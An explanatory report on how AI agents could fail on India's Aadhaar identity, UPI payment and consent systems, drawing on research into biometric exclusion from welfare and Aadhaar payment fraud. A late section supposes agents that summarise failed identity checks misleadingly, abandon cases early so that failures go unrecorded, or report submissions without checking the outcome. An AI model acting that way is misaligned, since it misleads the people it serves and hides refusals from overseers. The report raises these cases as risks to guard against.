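# How AI Agents Can Fail on National Identity and Payment Systems

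## The identity, payment and consent systems an agent would use

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions, such as ordering or paying, toward a goal a person has set. Agents are starting to use rails, the national systems that many organisations share to identify people, move money or exchange personal data. Agents can fail on rails in several ways. An office may refuse a person who is entitled to its service, or an impostor may pose as the person or as the agent. An agent may spend more than its owner allowed, or buy the wrong thing even though every signature is valid. A wrong record may also spread from one system to others.

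Rails come in three main kinds: digital identity, instant payments and data sharing based on consent. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (2025), in *Digital Public Infrastructure and Digital Financial Services*, counted 113 jurisdictions with at least one of them and 56, including India, with all three. The Unique Identification Authority of India (UIDAI) runs the country's identity system, Aadhaar, which gives each person a 12-digit number linked to biometric and personal data. The National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI) operates the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money instantly between bank accounts. DigiLocker and the Account Aggregator system carry documents and financial records. India shows both old and new problems, because researchers have documented Aadhaar's failures at length and NPCI is now preparing rules for payments by agents.

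UPI carried 24.72 billion transactions in November 2026, about 824 million a day, according to NPCI figures in the news agency IANS's *Festive cheer* (2026). They were worth 31.13 trillion rupees (roughly $320 billion). The October total was higher, at 25.47 billion transactions. In the first half of the year, UPI accounted for 86.7% of all payment transactions in India by number. UIDAI handles around 100 million identity checks a day and is preparing for 250 to 300 million, its chairman Neelkanth Mishra said in IANS's *UIDAI prepares Aadhaar infrastructure for 300 million daily authentications* (2026). At the current volume, an error in one check out of a thousand would mean about 100,000 errors a day.

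### One Aadhaar check

Authentication checks that the person or device making a request is the one it claims to be. For example, a shop that hands out subsidised grain may need to confirm that the woman at the counter is the woman on its list. Under UIDAI's *Aadhaar (Authentication and Offline Verification) Regulations, 2021*, only an organisation appointed by UIDAI, such as a government department, can send an Aadhaar authentication request. That organisation must first tell her what information UIDAI will return, what it will use the information for, and how else she could identify herself. Then it must obtain her consent and keep a record of it.

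To prove her identity, a person gives her Aadhaar number, or a 16-digit substitute that she can generate herself, and adds a fingerprint, an iris scan, a face image or a one-time code that UIDAI sends to her registered phone or e-mail address. A weaker mode uses only demographic details such as her name and date of birth. A fingerprint or iris scanner must be registered with UIDAI and must encrypt each reading at capture. According to UIDAI's *Authentication Ecosystem*, the server of the organisation checking her identity forwards the encrypted package to a licensed network company, which has a secured leased line to the central database.

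UIDAI then compares what she supplied with the record stored under that number. Every mode requires the number because UIDAI does not search the whole database for a matching fingerprint. UIDAI replies with a digitally signed "yes" or "no" and some technical details, but no personal data. The organisation must also notify her of the result, its own name, the time and the purpose.

UIDAI can answer "no" for several reasons. The customer's fingerprint may not match, or UIDAI may have deactivated her number. She may also have locked her biometrics, in which case every biometric request fails until she unlocks them. UIDAI sends a response code with the answer, and the organisation that made the request is supposed to explain the reason to her in clear language. Software that checks only the yes or no cannot distinguish a stranger from a customer who forgot to unlock her biometrics.

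Electronic know-your-customer checks, or e-KYC, take the same route but return personal data. A bank opening an account needs a name and address for its files, which a yes/no check does not supply. ITU's *e-KYC use cases in digital financial services* lists seven items in the reply: name, address, date of birth, gender, phone number, e-mail address and photograph. UIDAI allows e-KYC only with a one-time code or a biometric, not with demographic details alone. An agent that makes a mistake with a yes/no check can admit the wrong person or reject the right one. An agent that handles an e-KYC reply also holds personal data that it could pass on.

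A newer option does not use the central database at the time of the check. In December 2025, UIDAI's *Aadhaar (Authentication and Offline Verification) Amendment Regulations, 2025* introduced the Aadhaar Verifiable Credential, a signed document that a person can share in full or in part, for instance to prove their age without revealing their address. People manage the credential in the Aadhaar app, where they register by choosing the phone's SIM card, passing a face check and setting a six-digit PIN, according to UIDAI's *About Authentication*.

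### One UPI payment

A UPI payment involves more parties than the payer usually notices. *UPI 102* (Shandilya, 2021), an engineer's walk-through from the Indian company Setu, describes a payment from Alice to Bob. Alice has an account at HDFC Bank and pays through the app PhonePe. Bob uses Google Pay and banks with the State Bank of India.

The safeguards begin at registration. Alice's app verifies her phone number with a one-time code and computes a "device fingerprint", an identifier for her handset, which the app company stores. She chooses a UPI ID, which works as a payment address, links it to her bank account and sets a PIN of four or six digits. Her bank stores a salted hash of the PIN, a scrambled form, and never the PIN itself. After that a payment runs as follows:

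1. Alice enters Bob's UPI ID and an amount in her app.
2. A piece of NPCI's own code inside the app asks for her PIN and encrypts it.
3. The app computes the device fingerprint afresh. The app company's server compares it with the stored one and, if they match, sends the request to NPCI through a partner bank.
4. NPCI asks the bank behind Bob's UPI ID whether the address exists and which account it points to.
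5. NPCI passes the encrypted PIN to Alice's bank, which checks it, looks at her balance and daily limit, and debits her account.
6. NPCI tells Bob's bank to credit him, and both apps show a notification. The banks settle with each other afterwards.

In the second step, the code described in NPCI's *Unified Payments Interface Common Library Specifications* (2021) collects the PIN and returns only the encrypted result to the payment app. The encryption also mixes in the transaction number, the amount, identifiers for the device and the app, Alice's phone number, and both payment addresses. A thief who copied the encrypted PIN should therefore not be able to use it for another payee or a larger sum.

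The phone and the PIN together satisfy a general rule of the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank and payments regulator. RBI directions in force since April 2026 require at least two separate factors for a digital payment, each something the customer has, knows or is (Reserve Bank of India, 2025). Except in face-to-face card payments, the proof of at least one factor must be unique to the transaction.

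Phone biometrics can now replace the PIN for small UPI payments. ICICI Bank accepts a fingerprint or face for payments up to 5,000 rupees (about $52) and requires the PIN above that, as Garg reports in *ICICI Bank introduces biometric authentication for UPI payments*. Customers approved 611 million UPI payments with biometrics in June 2026, according to IANS's *Biometric authentication-based UPI transactions cross 600 million in June* (2026). The average payment was about 416 rupees. The phone matches the fingerprint or face itself, without using the Aadhaar database.

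Authorization is permission to carry out a particular action, and it is separate from proof of identity. A "yes" from the Aadhaar check establishes only that a number and a fingerprint belong together, and the department still has to decide whether the woman gets her grain. In UPI, Alice's PIN helps to show that she is Alice, and because NPCI's code ties the PIN to one payee and one amount, it also records her approval of that payment. This works well as long as the person who types the PIN is also the person who decided to pay. But when an agent is buying for her, Alice may have proved who she is without having seen what it is about to buy.

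### Data sharing, and what is particular to India

DigiLocker is a government service in which people store and share state-recognised digital versions of official documents. The Account Aggregator system lets people share their financial records. RBI-licensed companies transfer a customer's data from the institution that holds it, such as a bank, to one that wants it, such as a lender. Each transfer relies on a consent artefact, a machine-readable record of what the customer agreed to share. The data is encrypted, and the aggregator cannot read it. Both systems belong to a wider Indian plan for data sharing, the Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture, which CSIS's *Ten Years of UPI* groups with Aadhaar and UPI. The identity, payment and consent systems already overlap somewhat. In its 2025 directions, for example, the RBI invites banks to explore DigiLocker as a place for customers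 to confirm high-risk payments.

Brazil has divided the work differently. Its central bank both runs and regulates Pix, the country's instant payment system. In India, NPCI owns UPI and writes the rules for its participants, and the RBI oversees NPCI, so rules for agents have to pass through two institutions. Pix users normally approve a payment in the app of the institution that holds their money, using that institution's login. UPI lets Alice spend from an HDFC account through a different company's app, so it needs a shared PIN procedure and NPCI's code on every phone. An agent that could complete that one procedure could in principle spend from an account at any bank on the network.

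The European Union's identity wallet also differs from Aadhaar in that the holder keeps signed credentials on a phone and shows selected facts from them, with no central biometric match for each transaction. The Aadhaar Verifiable Credential brings India closer to that model, but the 100 million daily checks still go through the central database. An outage or a wrong entry there can affect every service that relies on it.

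### Three ways for an agent to reach a rail

The first is an official interface, which a system's operator builds specifically for agents. The operator can then register each agent, set limits on it and record that software made the request. NPCI's proposed Unified Agent Protocol would do this for UPI, where features such as UPI Circle and Reserve Pay already let account holders delegate payments or set aside money in advance. *When AI takes over the daily UPI payments* (Seth, 2026) cites a Reuters report that India is preparing to let agents make small routine payments within limits that users set beforehand, without users approving each one.

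Aadhaar is at an earlier stage. Kanchwala (2026), in *'Instead Of Humans Trying To Authenticate, They May Delegate It To Agents'*, reports from a Mumbai conference that Mishra expects agent uses to grow over the next three years and people to delegate authentication itself. At the same event, Jitendra Gupta of the financial company Jupiter proposed agents with very narrow powers, such as one that could share only an address and a photograph at a hotel desk. Such agents would fit the new credential better than the central check. Sajjanhar (2026), in *AI Agents and the Next Layer of India's Digital Infrastructure*, describes a much broader plan, from a white paper called Doot, for a citizen-owned agent built on all of India's digital rails. Sajjanhar objects that having such an agent gives a person no say over the systems that interpret and act for them.

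An agent can also reach these systems through a shop, bank or payment app that builds the agent into its own service and uses the access it already has. Formal responsibility is fairly clear. Under NPCI's rules, a third-party payment app takes part through a bank, which must ensure that the app's systems are secure and audited, and NPCI can audit them too. But UIDAI or NPCI deals with the company, and the company's own records may be the only ones that show whether a customer or a model chose the action. More companies are about to have this kind of access. In September 2026, UIDAI launched a kit that lets partner banks and businesses run Aadhaar face authentication locally (Business Today, *UIDAI launches new face authentication software development kit to ease Aadhaar access*, 2026).

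The third route needs only the user's permission. The agent operates the person's own apps and logins, reading the screen and pressing the buttons as the person would. The bank receives what appears to be an ordinary request from its customer. Limits and records designed for registered agents do not apply, because the agent is not registered. This route is the hardest of the three for an operator to supervise, and anyone whose agent can control a phone or a browser can use it.

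### Steps that assume a person with a phone

NPCI's *Unified Payment Interface API and Technology Specifications* (2016) states the original assumption that payment authentication and authorization "are always done using personal phone". This is only loosely true even of people, since some families share a phone, according to CSIS. The table shows what each check establishes and what happens to it when software starts the request. The last column is inferred from the design of the checks, not from recorded incidents.

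| Check | What it establishes | When an agent starts the request |
|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar fingerprint, iris or face | The right body is at the sensor | The agent has to stop and call the person |
| Aadhaar one-time code | Someone can read the registered phone or e-mail | An agent with access to messages can supply the code alone |
| Aadhaar demographic match | Someone knows the right details | An agent that stores the details can supply them alone |
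| UPI device fingerprint | The request comes from the registered handset | An agent on that handset passes, and one on a remote server should fail |
| UPI PIN | Someone who knows the PIN approved this payee and amount | The person types it, or has given it to the agent and the bank cannot tell |
| Phone biometric for a small UPI payment | An enrolled finger or face is at the phone | The agent has to stop and call the person |

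Of these, one-time codes seem to be the weakest evidence that a person is paying attention. NPCI's code has been able to detect them automatically since 2016, as a convenience, so software could read them long before anyone proposed using AI agents with these systems.

Some payments already happen with no person present. The RBI exempts recurring payments after the first from the two-factor rule, and NPCI does not ask for a PIN when a mandate, a recorded authorization to pay, comes due. Usually the customer has approved a known payee, such as an electricity company, and the software only has to pay on the right day. In Seth's example, a customer tells an agent to restock the usual items and keep the weekly groceries under 2,000 rupees. This instruction is looser because the agent picks the shop, the goods and the time of purchase. A bank can confirm the handset, the account and the limit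 for that purchase without knowing whether these were the groceries the customer meant.

An agent may find the right scheme, fill in the form and book the appointment, but the applicant must still pass a biometric check, such as a fingerprint scan. Many people with valid claims have failed at this step.

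## How identity checks shut out people who are entitled

An exclusion error occurs when someone is refused a service they are entitled to. Aadhaar's exclusion errors have done the most harm in welfare, where India's Supreme Court ruled in September 2018 that the government may make Aadhaar compulsory. In *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2022) counted 183 central government schemes that use Aadhaar and 301 uses by state governments. The refusals described below happened in ration shops, banks and village childcare centres, and none involved an AI agent.

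### Four points at which people fail

The most familiar cause of wrongful exclusion is a finger, eye or face that does not match the record. Age and manual work wear fingerprints down. A.B. Pandey, then UIDAI's chief executive, told the Supreme Court that authentication for government services failed as often as 12% of the time in 2018, according to the researchers Rishabh Malhotra and Anmol Somanchi in The Wire. The share of people who went without a service was lower because some got through on a later attempt. A second kind of scan can help, but it can also fail. One district put iris scanners in all 471 of its ration depots in June 2026 for elderly people and labourers whose fingerprints would not scan. The newspaper Punjabi Jagran warned that anyone who had a lens implanted in an eye after enrolling must update their Aadhaar record before collecting food.

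A person with readable fingerprints can still fail an identity check because nobody has linked her Aadhaar number to the right record. Indian officials call this linking "seeding". At a typical ration shop, the dealer types in the household's ration card number, and the machine lists the family members whose Aadhaar numbers are linked to that card. Someone missing from the list never reaches the fingerprint scan. A misspelt name or one wrong digit can have the same effect.

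Networks and servers also fail. *AI Facial Recognition Is Denying Food To Pregnant Women Across India* (Rizwan, 2026) describes a childcare worker in the eastern state of Jharkhand who spends nearly 1,000 rupees (about $10) a month taking people to an office 12 kilometres away, where the signal is strong enough to verify them. Another woman went to a government office twice to replace an old Aadhaar photograph, and both times staff told her the server was down.

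The last cause is deletion. A department decides that an unlinked or unused record is probably fake and removes it. The person then has no record to be checked against, and she may find out only when the food or money stops.

### The Jharkhand experiment

The best evidence on how much these failures matter comes from Jharkhand's part of the Public Distribution System, India's largest welfare programme. The programme sells grain through licensed shops at 80 to 90% below the market price, and each member of an eligible household can buy five kilograms a month. The discount gives shop dealers a motive to sell the grain on the open market instead. Economists call this loss leakage and define it as the value of what the government sends minus the value of what households receive.

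For their study *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (2020), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar persuaded the state government to introduce fingerprint checks in random order across 132 sub-districts. Of these, 87 got the fingerprint machines from August 2016, and the other 45 had to wait until the following spring. They matched government delivery records with interviews of nearly 4,000 households, whom they tried to visit four times. The sample represents 15.1 million people.

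In the areas still waiting, the government was sending goods worth 579 rupees per ration card per month (about $9 at the time), after subtracting what households paid. Households received 463 rupees' worth, so leakage was 20%. In any given month, about 15% of households got nothing. Few of these cases were "ghosts", cards in the name of a household that does not exist, since ghosts made up at most 3% of all cards. Jharkhand therefore had little of the kind of fraud that fingerprint checks are good at exposing.

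The checks did not reduce leakage. The average household received about as much as before but spent 17% more in time and money to collect it, partly because wasted trips rose from 0.13 to 0.26 a month. The share of households receiving nothing rose by 2.4 percentage points, an estimate significant only at the 10% level. Extrapolated to the districts the sample represents, the increase comes to nearly 300,000 people.

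The losses fell mainly on the 23% of households that had no Aadhaar number linked to their card at the start. Their chance of getting nothing rose by 10 percentage points, and on average they lost an eighth of the value they would otherwise have received. They were also poorer and less educated than other households. A weak phone signal did not make the effects worse, though many people had feared it would be the main problem. This may be partly because 15% of shops had offline machines, which stored fingerprints for later instead of checking them on the spot.

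### What happened when the state counted the grain

The fingerprint machines also kept a digital record of every sale, and in July 2017 the state began using it to decide how much grain to send each shop. Until then, each shop had received enough grain every month for all its customers, regardless of how much it had handed out. Under the new policy, called reconciliation, the state subtracted the grain that the shop should still have had in stock.

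If a dealer hands out 85% of his grain each month, his recorded surplus after eight months is 8 × 15%, or 120% of a month's supply, so the state sends him nothing in the ninth month. His customers still get their usual grain that month if he has kept the surplus, but go without if he has sold it.

Many dealers had sold it. The table compares areas where the machines had been running for about eleven months with areas where they had been running for two. Recorded surpluses were large in the areas where they had been running longer.

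| Effect of reconciliation | Machines for eleven months | Machines for two months |
|---|---|---|
| Average recorded stock per shop at the start | 7,715 kg | 3,346 kg |
| Fall in the value of grain sent, first month | 37% | 19% |
| Part of that fall borne by households, first month | 34% | 22% |
| Part borne by households over four months | 49% | 34% |
| Rise in the share of people receiving nothing, first month | 13 percentage points | 4.3 percentage points |

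Reconciliation began everywhere at once, so this part of the study is a before-and-after comparison, not a randomized experiment. It is still fairly convincing because deliveries of rice and wheat fell sharply in July, while those of sugar, salt and kerosene, which the state did not reconcile, hardly changed.

Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that reconciliation left another 1.2 to 1.7 million people without rations in its first month. The range depends on when districts outside the study got their machines. Adding the 300,000 from the fingerprint stage gives 1.5 to 2 million people who lost access at some point. The working paper's conclusion gives "over two million", which does not fit its own estimates. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025), the journal version, gives 1.5 to 2 million in its abstract. After complaints from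 dealers and customers, the state suspended reconciliation within four months and brought it back the next year.

Households in the survey also reported receiving less grain than the fingerprint machines recorded. A matching fingerprint proves that the customer was in the shop, but the dealer can still keep part of her grain.

### Was it worth it, and what caused the harm?

Jean Drèze and co-authors surveyed 890 Jharkhand households in June 2017 and concluded that compulsory fingerprint checks brought "pain without gain". In a 2020 reply on the economics site Ideas for India, they welcomed the experiment's results, which agreed with their own, but objected to Muralidharan and colleagues' public claim that leakage had gone down.

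Drèze and his co-authors are right that the randomized part of the study found no fall in leakage. The fall appeared only after reconciliation and faded within about three months. They call it a temporary recovery of past losses, in which the state withheld grain to make up for what dealers had already stolen, and households bore much of the loss. By their reading of the estimates, leakage in the fourth month was above its earlier trend. Muralidharan and colleagues stand by their interpretation. They argue that leakage did fall meaningfully, and that the exclusion does not prove it was a mistake to use the checks. If only lasting reductions in theft count, these four months brought little benefit to weigh against more than a million people going without food.

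The other disagreement is about whether a gentler introduction would have avoided the harm. Muralidharan and colleagues estimate that if the state had given dealers a "clean slate" and ignored grain missing from earlier months, leakage would have fallen by 77% and households would have lost nothing. Shops in areas chosen by lottery to get the machines early had larger recorded surpluses as a result, so the economists could compare the two groups and project the result to a surplus of zero. Drèze and his colleagues consider this very speculative. They doubt the statistical method and add that reconciliation needs complete sales records, which smart cards could supply without a central fingerprint check.

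Evidence from the southern state of Andhra Pradesh partly supports both sides. The state introduced biometric smart cards for pensions and public-works wages over several years and let officials pay people manually when a check failed. After two years, fewer than half of payments went through the biometric check, yet leakage had fallen and recipients had not suffered. In later surveys, 93% of respondents in Andhra Pradesh viewed the programme favourably, compared with 44% in Jharkhand. A gradual rollout with manual exceptions can work, but Andhra Pradesh used a different technology, and Drèze and his co-authors interpret the same result as evidence for smart cards.

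Unlinked ration cards were largely a result of haste. By May 2018 more than 99% of cards in the study areas had at least one Aadhaar number attached, so a later deadline would have spared many households. More time would not help people with worn fingerprints. Drèze and his co-authors describe Olasi, a widow whose fingerprints the machine cannot read. Before reconciliation, her dealer gave her rice anyway, at no loss to himself. Afterwards, any rice he gave her without a recorded sale was deducted from his next delivery. Only a permanent exception would help her.

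Dealers, rather than the technology, cause some failures. According to Drèze and his co-authors, dealers sometimes tell a customer that her fingerprint has failed when it has matched.

### Deleted cards and stopped pensions

News reports about the study often quoted the finding that 88% of deleted ration cards belonged to genuine households. The figure appears in a footnote in the paper. According to The Wire, the state had cancelled 213 of the 3,901 cards in the sample, of which 26 were fake and the other 187 (88%) belonged to genuine households.

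The figure is descriptive and does not come from the randomized comparison. "Genuine" means that the household existed, not that it was eligible for rations. Drèze and his co-authors accept that some of these households may have been ineligible, though they expect few were, since most rural households in Jharkhand qualify. In the ten study districts, the state deleted 144,161 cards between October 2016 and May 2018, about 6% of the total. It deleted 36% of the unlinked cards and 2% of the linked ones. Unlinked cards were more likely to be ghosts, but ghosts were so rare that deleting unlinked cards mostly affected real families.

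Malhotra and Somanchi checked a similar purge of pensions in Khunti, a town in Jharkhand. The state government had announced the deletion of nearly 300,000 "fake" pensioners and savings of 2 billion rupees, but would not publish the names. Local officials gave the researchers the list for Khunti. In December 2017 they looked for 90 of the 103 people on it, three-quarters of them women.

For 84% of the 90 deletions, the official reason was "discontinue", a code for failed Aadhaar linking. The researchers found that about 35% of the deletions were living pensioners who had lost money because of failed or faulty linking. About half of these had received nothing since October 2016, and the others had missed some months. Another 19% had died and 3% had moved away. Even if everyone the researchers could not trace was fake, fakes and duplicates made up at most 28% of the deletions and 3% of all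 pensions in the wards they visited. The sample is small and comes from one town, but it refutes the claim that the deleted pensioners were all fake.

The individual cases in the survey show how small the faults were. Aamna Khatun, who was 70, lost her pension after someone mistyped the last digit of her Aadhaar number. Asha Devi's Aadhaar card spelled her name "Aasha", and bank staff thought that was why her money had stopped. Mangri Pahnain, who rarely left home, learned of the linking rule when her payments stopped. She then submitted her details, but the pension still did not resume. Bhoja Mahto's pension resumed after eight months, but he did not receive the roughly 5,000 rupees he had missed.

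Deletion continues on a larger scale. Hindustan Times' *Centre to disable 15.8 million ‘inactive’ ration cards from October* (2026) reported that holders would have three months to reactivate their cards through e-KYC. The first phase covers cards unused for six months, according to a September 2026 report in the Malayalam newspaper Mathrubhumi. Some of these cards are surely fake or belong to people who no longer want the grain. But in the Jharkhand study, only about 1% of the real households that never collected their rations said they didn't need them. The others had tried and failed, or had not tried because they expected to fail. Someone whose fingerprint never works may well look inactive after six months, and would then have to pass another identity check to reactivate the card.

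### Face checks since 2025

Face recognition avoids the problem of worn fingerprints, and India has adopted it quickly. In July 2025 the Ministry of Women and Child Development made face checks compulsory for take-home rations, the food that village childcare centres give to pregnant women, new mothers and young children. A woman must first complete e-KYC, an electronic identity check, using a one-time code sent to her registered phone. A worker then photographs her with a phone, and the government's Poshan Tracker app compares the picture with her Aadhaar photograph. By August 2025 about 76.9% of recipients had completed e-KYC, according to the legal blog I-CONnect.

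Rizwan interviewed more than 15 childcare workers in three states, as well as women who had failed the check. A 26-year-old mother in Jharkhand no longer resembled the photograph UIDAI had taken when she was 18. Her husband, who worked on a building site in Delhi, had the phone that received her codes. A woman in Bihar, anaemic and nine months pregnant, had gone four months without the food. She expected her face to change again after the birth. One worker said a single match could take ten minutes, during which she would ask the woman to wipe off sweat, remove her headscarf or move closer to the door. The ministry has not disclosed whether anyone tested the system on pregnant women before it was introduced.

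The number of people who have lost food is much harder to establish. At the end of 2025 the ministry reported that 27.9 million people had received rations through face recognition. Deccan Herald gives this as 52.68% of 47.3 million, although those two counts give 59%. The figures don't fully support Rizwan's conclusion that nearly half of those eligible were "locked out", because some of them may have been waiting for a first scan or have received food without one.

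South First's *Poshan Tracker* (2026) reports that 97.87% of beneficiaries had passed e-KYC and a face match by June 2026, which left 932,322 people unmatched. The rate was 99.94% in Karnataka but only 74.99% in Arunachal Pradesh, in the mountainous north-east. When two members of parliament asked how many people had gone without food, or received it late, because of failed checks, the minister answered with the matching rate.

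A centre's matching rate can also rise because workers remove people who keep failing the check. Workers told Rizwan that supervisors wanted to see "100%" on the dashboard and instructed them to remove women who kept failing and enrol others who could pass. These are allegations from a small number of places, but the same incentive exists wherever officials judge a centre by its matching rate.

Younger children now face the same requirement. Decode's *India’s Facial Recognition Drive On Hungry Children Is Erasing Them* (2026) describes a four-year-old who attends preschool every day but is missing from the app because her birth certificate, from a private hospital, is not accepted. The Hindi newspaper Patrika reported in October 2026 that UIDAI has since launched face authentication for the main food-ration system as well.

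### Why a small failure rate can refuse the same people every time

Even a small failure rate can mean many refusals at national scale. If 100 million people each took one identity check and 2% failed, for example, 2 million people would be refused.

If a fingerprint check fails 2% of 100 million people, 2 million people will need to try again. Suppose each of them tries twice more. If failures were pure chance, like a badly placed finger, the proportion who failed all three times would be 0.02 × 0.02 × 0.02, or eight in a million, which would leave 800 people without the service. If the 2 million have fingerprints that no scanner can read, they will all fail both retries, and fail again next month.

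A mix of permanent and chance failures is more realistic. Suppose 1 million people can never pass, and another 1 million fail the first time by chance. After three attempts, everyone in the first group and about a hundred people in the second are still shut out.

All three versions begin with the same 98% success rate, so an official cannot tell from that figure whether retries will solve the problem. To find out, UIDAI or a welfare department would have to count the people who fail repeatedly and track what happens to them. The Jharkhand results look most like the mixture. Wasted trips doubled, but most households eventually got their grain, and the serious losses fell on a minority.

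### What an agent could ease, and what it could hide

The possible effects of agents described here are inferred from the earlier refusals, not observed. Much of the trouble in Khunti was paperwork, and an agent could have helped with that. It could have noticed that "Asha" and "Aasha" differed before the bank did, or warned a pensioner of a deadline in her own language. It could also have read the notice that must follow every Aadhaar check. If a dealer falsely claimed that a customer's fingerprint had failed, the agent could then have told her that UIDAI had answered "yes".

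| Why the check failed | What an agent could do | What still needs a person or an office |
|---|---|---|
| Finger, eye or face does not match | Explain the response code, find a permitted alternative, book an update | She has to be at a sensor, or an official has to accept other proof |
| Missing or wrong link | Compare names and digits across documents, fill in the correction form | The bank or department has to change its record |
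| Network or server failure | Try again later and log each failure | Someone has to decide whether to hand over the food meanwhile |
| Deleted record | Notice the missed payment, ask for the reason, draft an appeal | An official has to restore the entry |

An agent cannot supply a readable fingerprint or travel to an office in someone's place. Soma Tidu, a disabled man in Khunti with no close relatives, could not get to the office that might have restored his pension. The people Aadhaar has excluded most often are also among the least likely to have a suitable phone, so agents may mainly help applicants who would have managed without them.

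Agents could also make refusals harder to see, most simply by summarizing them badly. Suppose an identity check fails to confirm who a woman is, and the agent tells her that she does not qualify. Nobody has yet looked at whether she is entitled, but she has no reason to appeal against a decision that seems to be about her income or age.

An agent can also fail people by giving up early. It might drop an application after an error on a form, or because past attempts suggest the face match will fail. UIDAI would then have no record of a failed check, and the department would have no record of a rejected claim. Official failure rates would fall even though fewer people got help. An agent might also truthfully report that it had submitted the form and booked the appointment, but never check whether the money arrived.

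The danger is greater when the agent works for the department. A department could measure the agent by the number of cases it closes, much as supervisors now watch dashboards, and the quickest way to close a difficult case is to treat the first refusal as final. Human staff sometimes make exceptions. A childcare worker in Jharkhand told Rizwan that she had orders to remove at least four children from the list because the app did not recognise their mothers, but that she still feeds them from the little she has. Olasi's dealer once did much the same. Software in their place would make such an exception only if somebody had written a rule for it.

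A more careful agent would treat a failed check as unresolved. It would tell the person which step failed, keep the response code, look up the permitted alternatives and pass the case to a named official before any deadline. It should also stop repeating a check that has failed several times for the same reason.

### Fallback routes

The Supreme Court's ruling required governments to provide a way around failed checks, but many existing workarounds depend on the same phones and records that caused the failure. In Jharkhand, a customer whose fingerprint failed three times could ask for a one-time code by text message. Muralidharan and colleagues found in their 2022 review that few ration customers have a phone number that is consistently available and correctly linked to Aadhaar. Offline face matching, which the Poshan Tracker allows, works without a signal but doesn't help a woman who no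 longer looks like her photograph.

Accepting other documents is more promising. Since February 2026 childcare workers have been able to upload a voter card, passport, bank passbook or ration card for a pregnant or nursing woman, though a supervisor must approve it before her name enters the system. On 14 October 2026 the Ministry of Social Justice and Empowerment issued a broader notification. It lets people in the ministry's schemes prove their identity with documents such as a voter card when they have no Aadhaar or their biometrics fail, according to Patrika's *आधार के बिना भी मिलेगा योजना का लाभ* (2026). Staff at the counter may not know about the rule or apply it. The Poshan Tracker also lets a woman who cannot come to the centre name someone else to collect her food, which helps only if she knows someone who can go.

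The fallbacks with the best record are simple. In Andhra Pradesh, when the scanner failed, officials took fingerprints on paper or a trusted local official vouched for the person. Muralidharan and colleagues credit these methods with a significant reduction in exclusion. Neither requires the recipient to have a phone, an app or an agent. These fallbacks will matter more if agents become common, because a department that receives most applications through agents may be tempted to close its counters. The people still using those counters would include many of those automated checks cannot recognise.

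Departments could also check less often. If a department is worried about ghost households, verifying the list every few years may be enough, and nobody would have to pass a scan to buy this month's rice. The minister responsible for the childcare programme said in 2026 that a woman needs to complete e-KYC and face matching only once. But workers told Rizwan that women who miss later scans disappear from the list, even in months when the centre has no food to give. Some schemes do need a check at every visit, such as those that let people collect rations from any shop in the country, because the system must track what they have already taken.

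Muralidharan and colleagues suggest checking whether any of this works by regularly phoning a random sample of recipients to ask whether the food or money arrived. Somebody would have to visit recipients without phones.

Manual routes carry a risk of fraud, since a dealer can record a sale to a customer who never came, or a stranger can collect a pension with a borrowed document. Andhra Pradesh's experience suggests this risk is manageable, because leakage fell there even while more than half of payments bypassed the biometric check.

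## Impersonation of people and of agents

Identity checks can also fail by accepting someone they should refuse. An impostor may pass as another person, a false agent may pass as one that a payment company has approved, or a real agent may log in as its owner and look to the bank like an ordinary customer. Indian officials have documented human impostors for years, but the evidence on agents comes mostly from technical documents and small experiments.

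### Copied fingerprints

The Aadhaar Enabled Payment System (AePS), which NPCI operates, lets people use a bank account without a card or a PIN. A customer gives her Aadhaar number and usually a fingerprint to an operator with a terminal. She can then withdraw or deposit cash, transfer money or check her balance. *Transactions and financial fraud through Aadhar Enabled Payment System* (India's Ministry of Finance, 2023) reports that AePS served 341 million customers in the year to March 2023.

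Anyone who has a customer's Aadhaar number and a good enough copy of her fingerprint can try to pass as her, and she can't replace a stolen fingerprint as she could a PIN. In the Indian Ministry of Finance's *Cyber Fraud* (2024), the RBI said that these frauds most often start with numbers and fingerprints taken from other records, mainly land and property registrations. A police officer in the northern state of Haryana described the same source in Scroll's *11% of cyber financial frauds done through Aadhaar-enabled payment in 2023*, adding that some of the land documents were on a public government website. UIDAI said that nobody had reported any cloning of Aadhaar data, according to the ministry's *Aadhaar-enabled Payment System* (2023). Both accounts can be true, because a thief doesn't need to break into the central database if another office has published the same fingerprint.

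Official figures on the scale of the problem come from several bodies that count different things. The last two rows are from *Rise in Digital Payment Frauds* (2026), by India's Ministry of Finance.

| What officials counted | Period | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' losses, from NPCI | January 2019 to May 2023 | 58.6 million rupees (about $610,000) |
| AePS complaints to the RBI's ombudsman | 12 November 2021 to March 2022 | 293 |
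| AePS complaints to the RBI's ombudsman | April 2022 to March 2023 | 1,829 |
| AePS share of online financial fraud, from the home ministry's cybercrime centre | 2023 | 11% |
| AePS and other Aadhaar frauds reported by banks | April 2024 to March 2025 | 366 cases, 3.2 million rupees |
| AePS and other Aadhaar frauds reported by banks | April 2025 to March 2026 | 3,319 cases, 21.9 million rupees |

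The losses NPCI recorded were only about 5 rupees for every million that passed through the system. They are also hard to reconcile with the home ministry's figure. The ministry's helpline received 1.3 million complaints of online financial fraud in 2023, according to Biometric Update's *India's Aadhaar payment system AePS sees rising financial fraud cases*. If 11% of those concerned AePS, that is about 143,000 complaints in a year. NPCI recorded losses of 7.8 million rupees for the first five months of 2023, which would be only about 130 rupees per complaint in that period. NPCI's total probably leaves out many losses that customers reported to the police.

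The ninefold rise in the banks' figures also needs careful interpretation. Since July 2024 banks have reported only frauds committed against the bank itself, so many cases with a customer as the victim are probably missing. The Aadhaar category has no entries before 2024–25, and some of the rise may come from banks getting used to the category. Even so, Aadhaar-related cases made up 55% of the 5,997 digital payment frauds that banks reported in 2025–26.

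UIDAI's main technical countermeasure is a liveness check. It combines a map of a fingerprint's ridge points with an image of the finger, and software looks for signs of a copy. People can also lock their biometrics. The government told parliament in 2024 that AePS cash withdrawals and purchases were capped at a combined 50,000 rupees (about $520) a month, and that banks were to let customers switch off AePS debits. NPCI gives banks free software that monitors payments for fraud in real time.

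The Reserve Bank of India's *Aadhaar Enabled Payment System* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires banks to check a terminal operator's identity as they would a customer's, and to check it again if the operator goes three months without a transaction. Banks must also monitor where each operator works, how many payments go through the terminal, and how fast.

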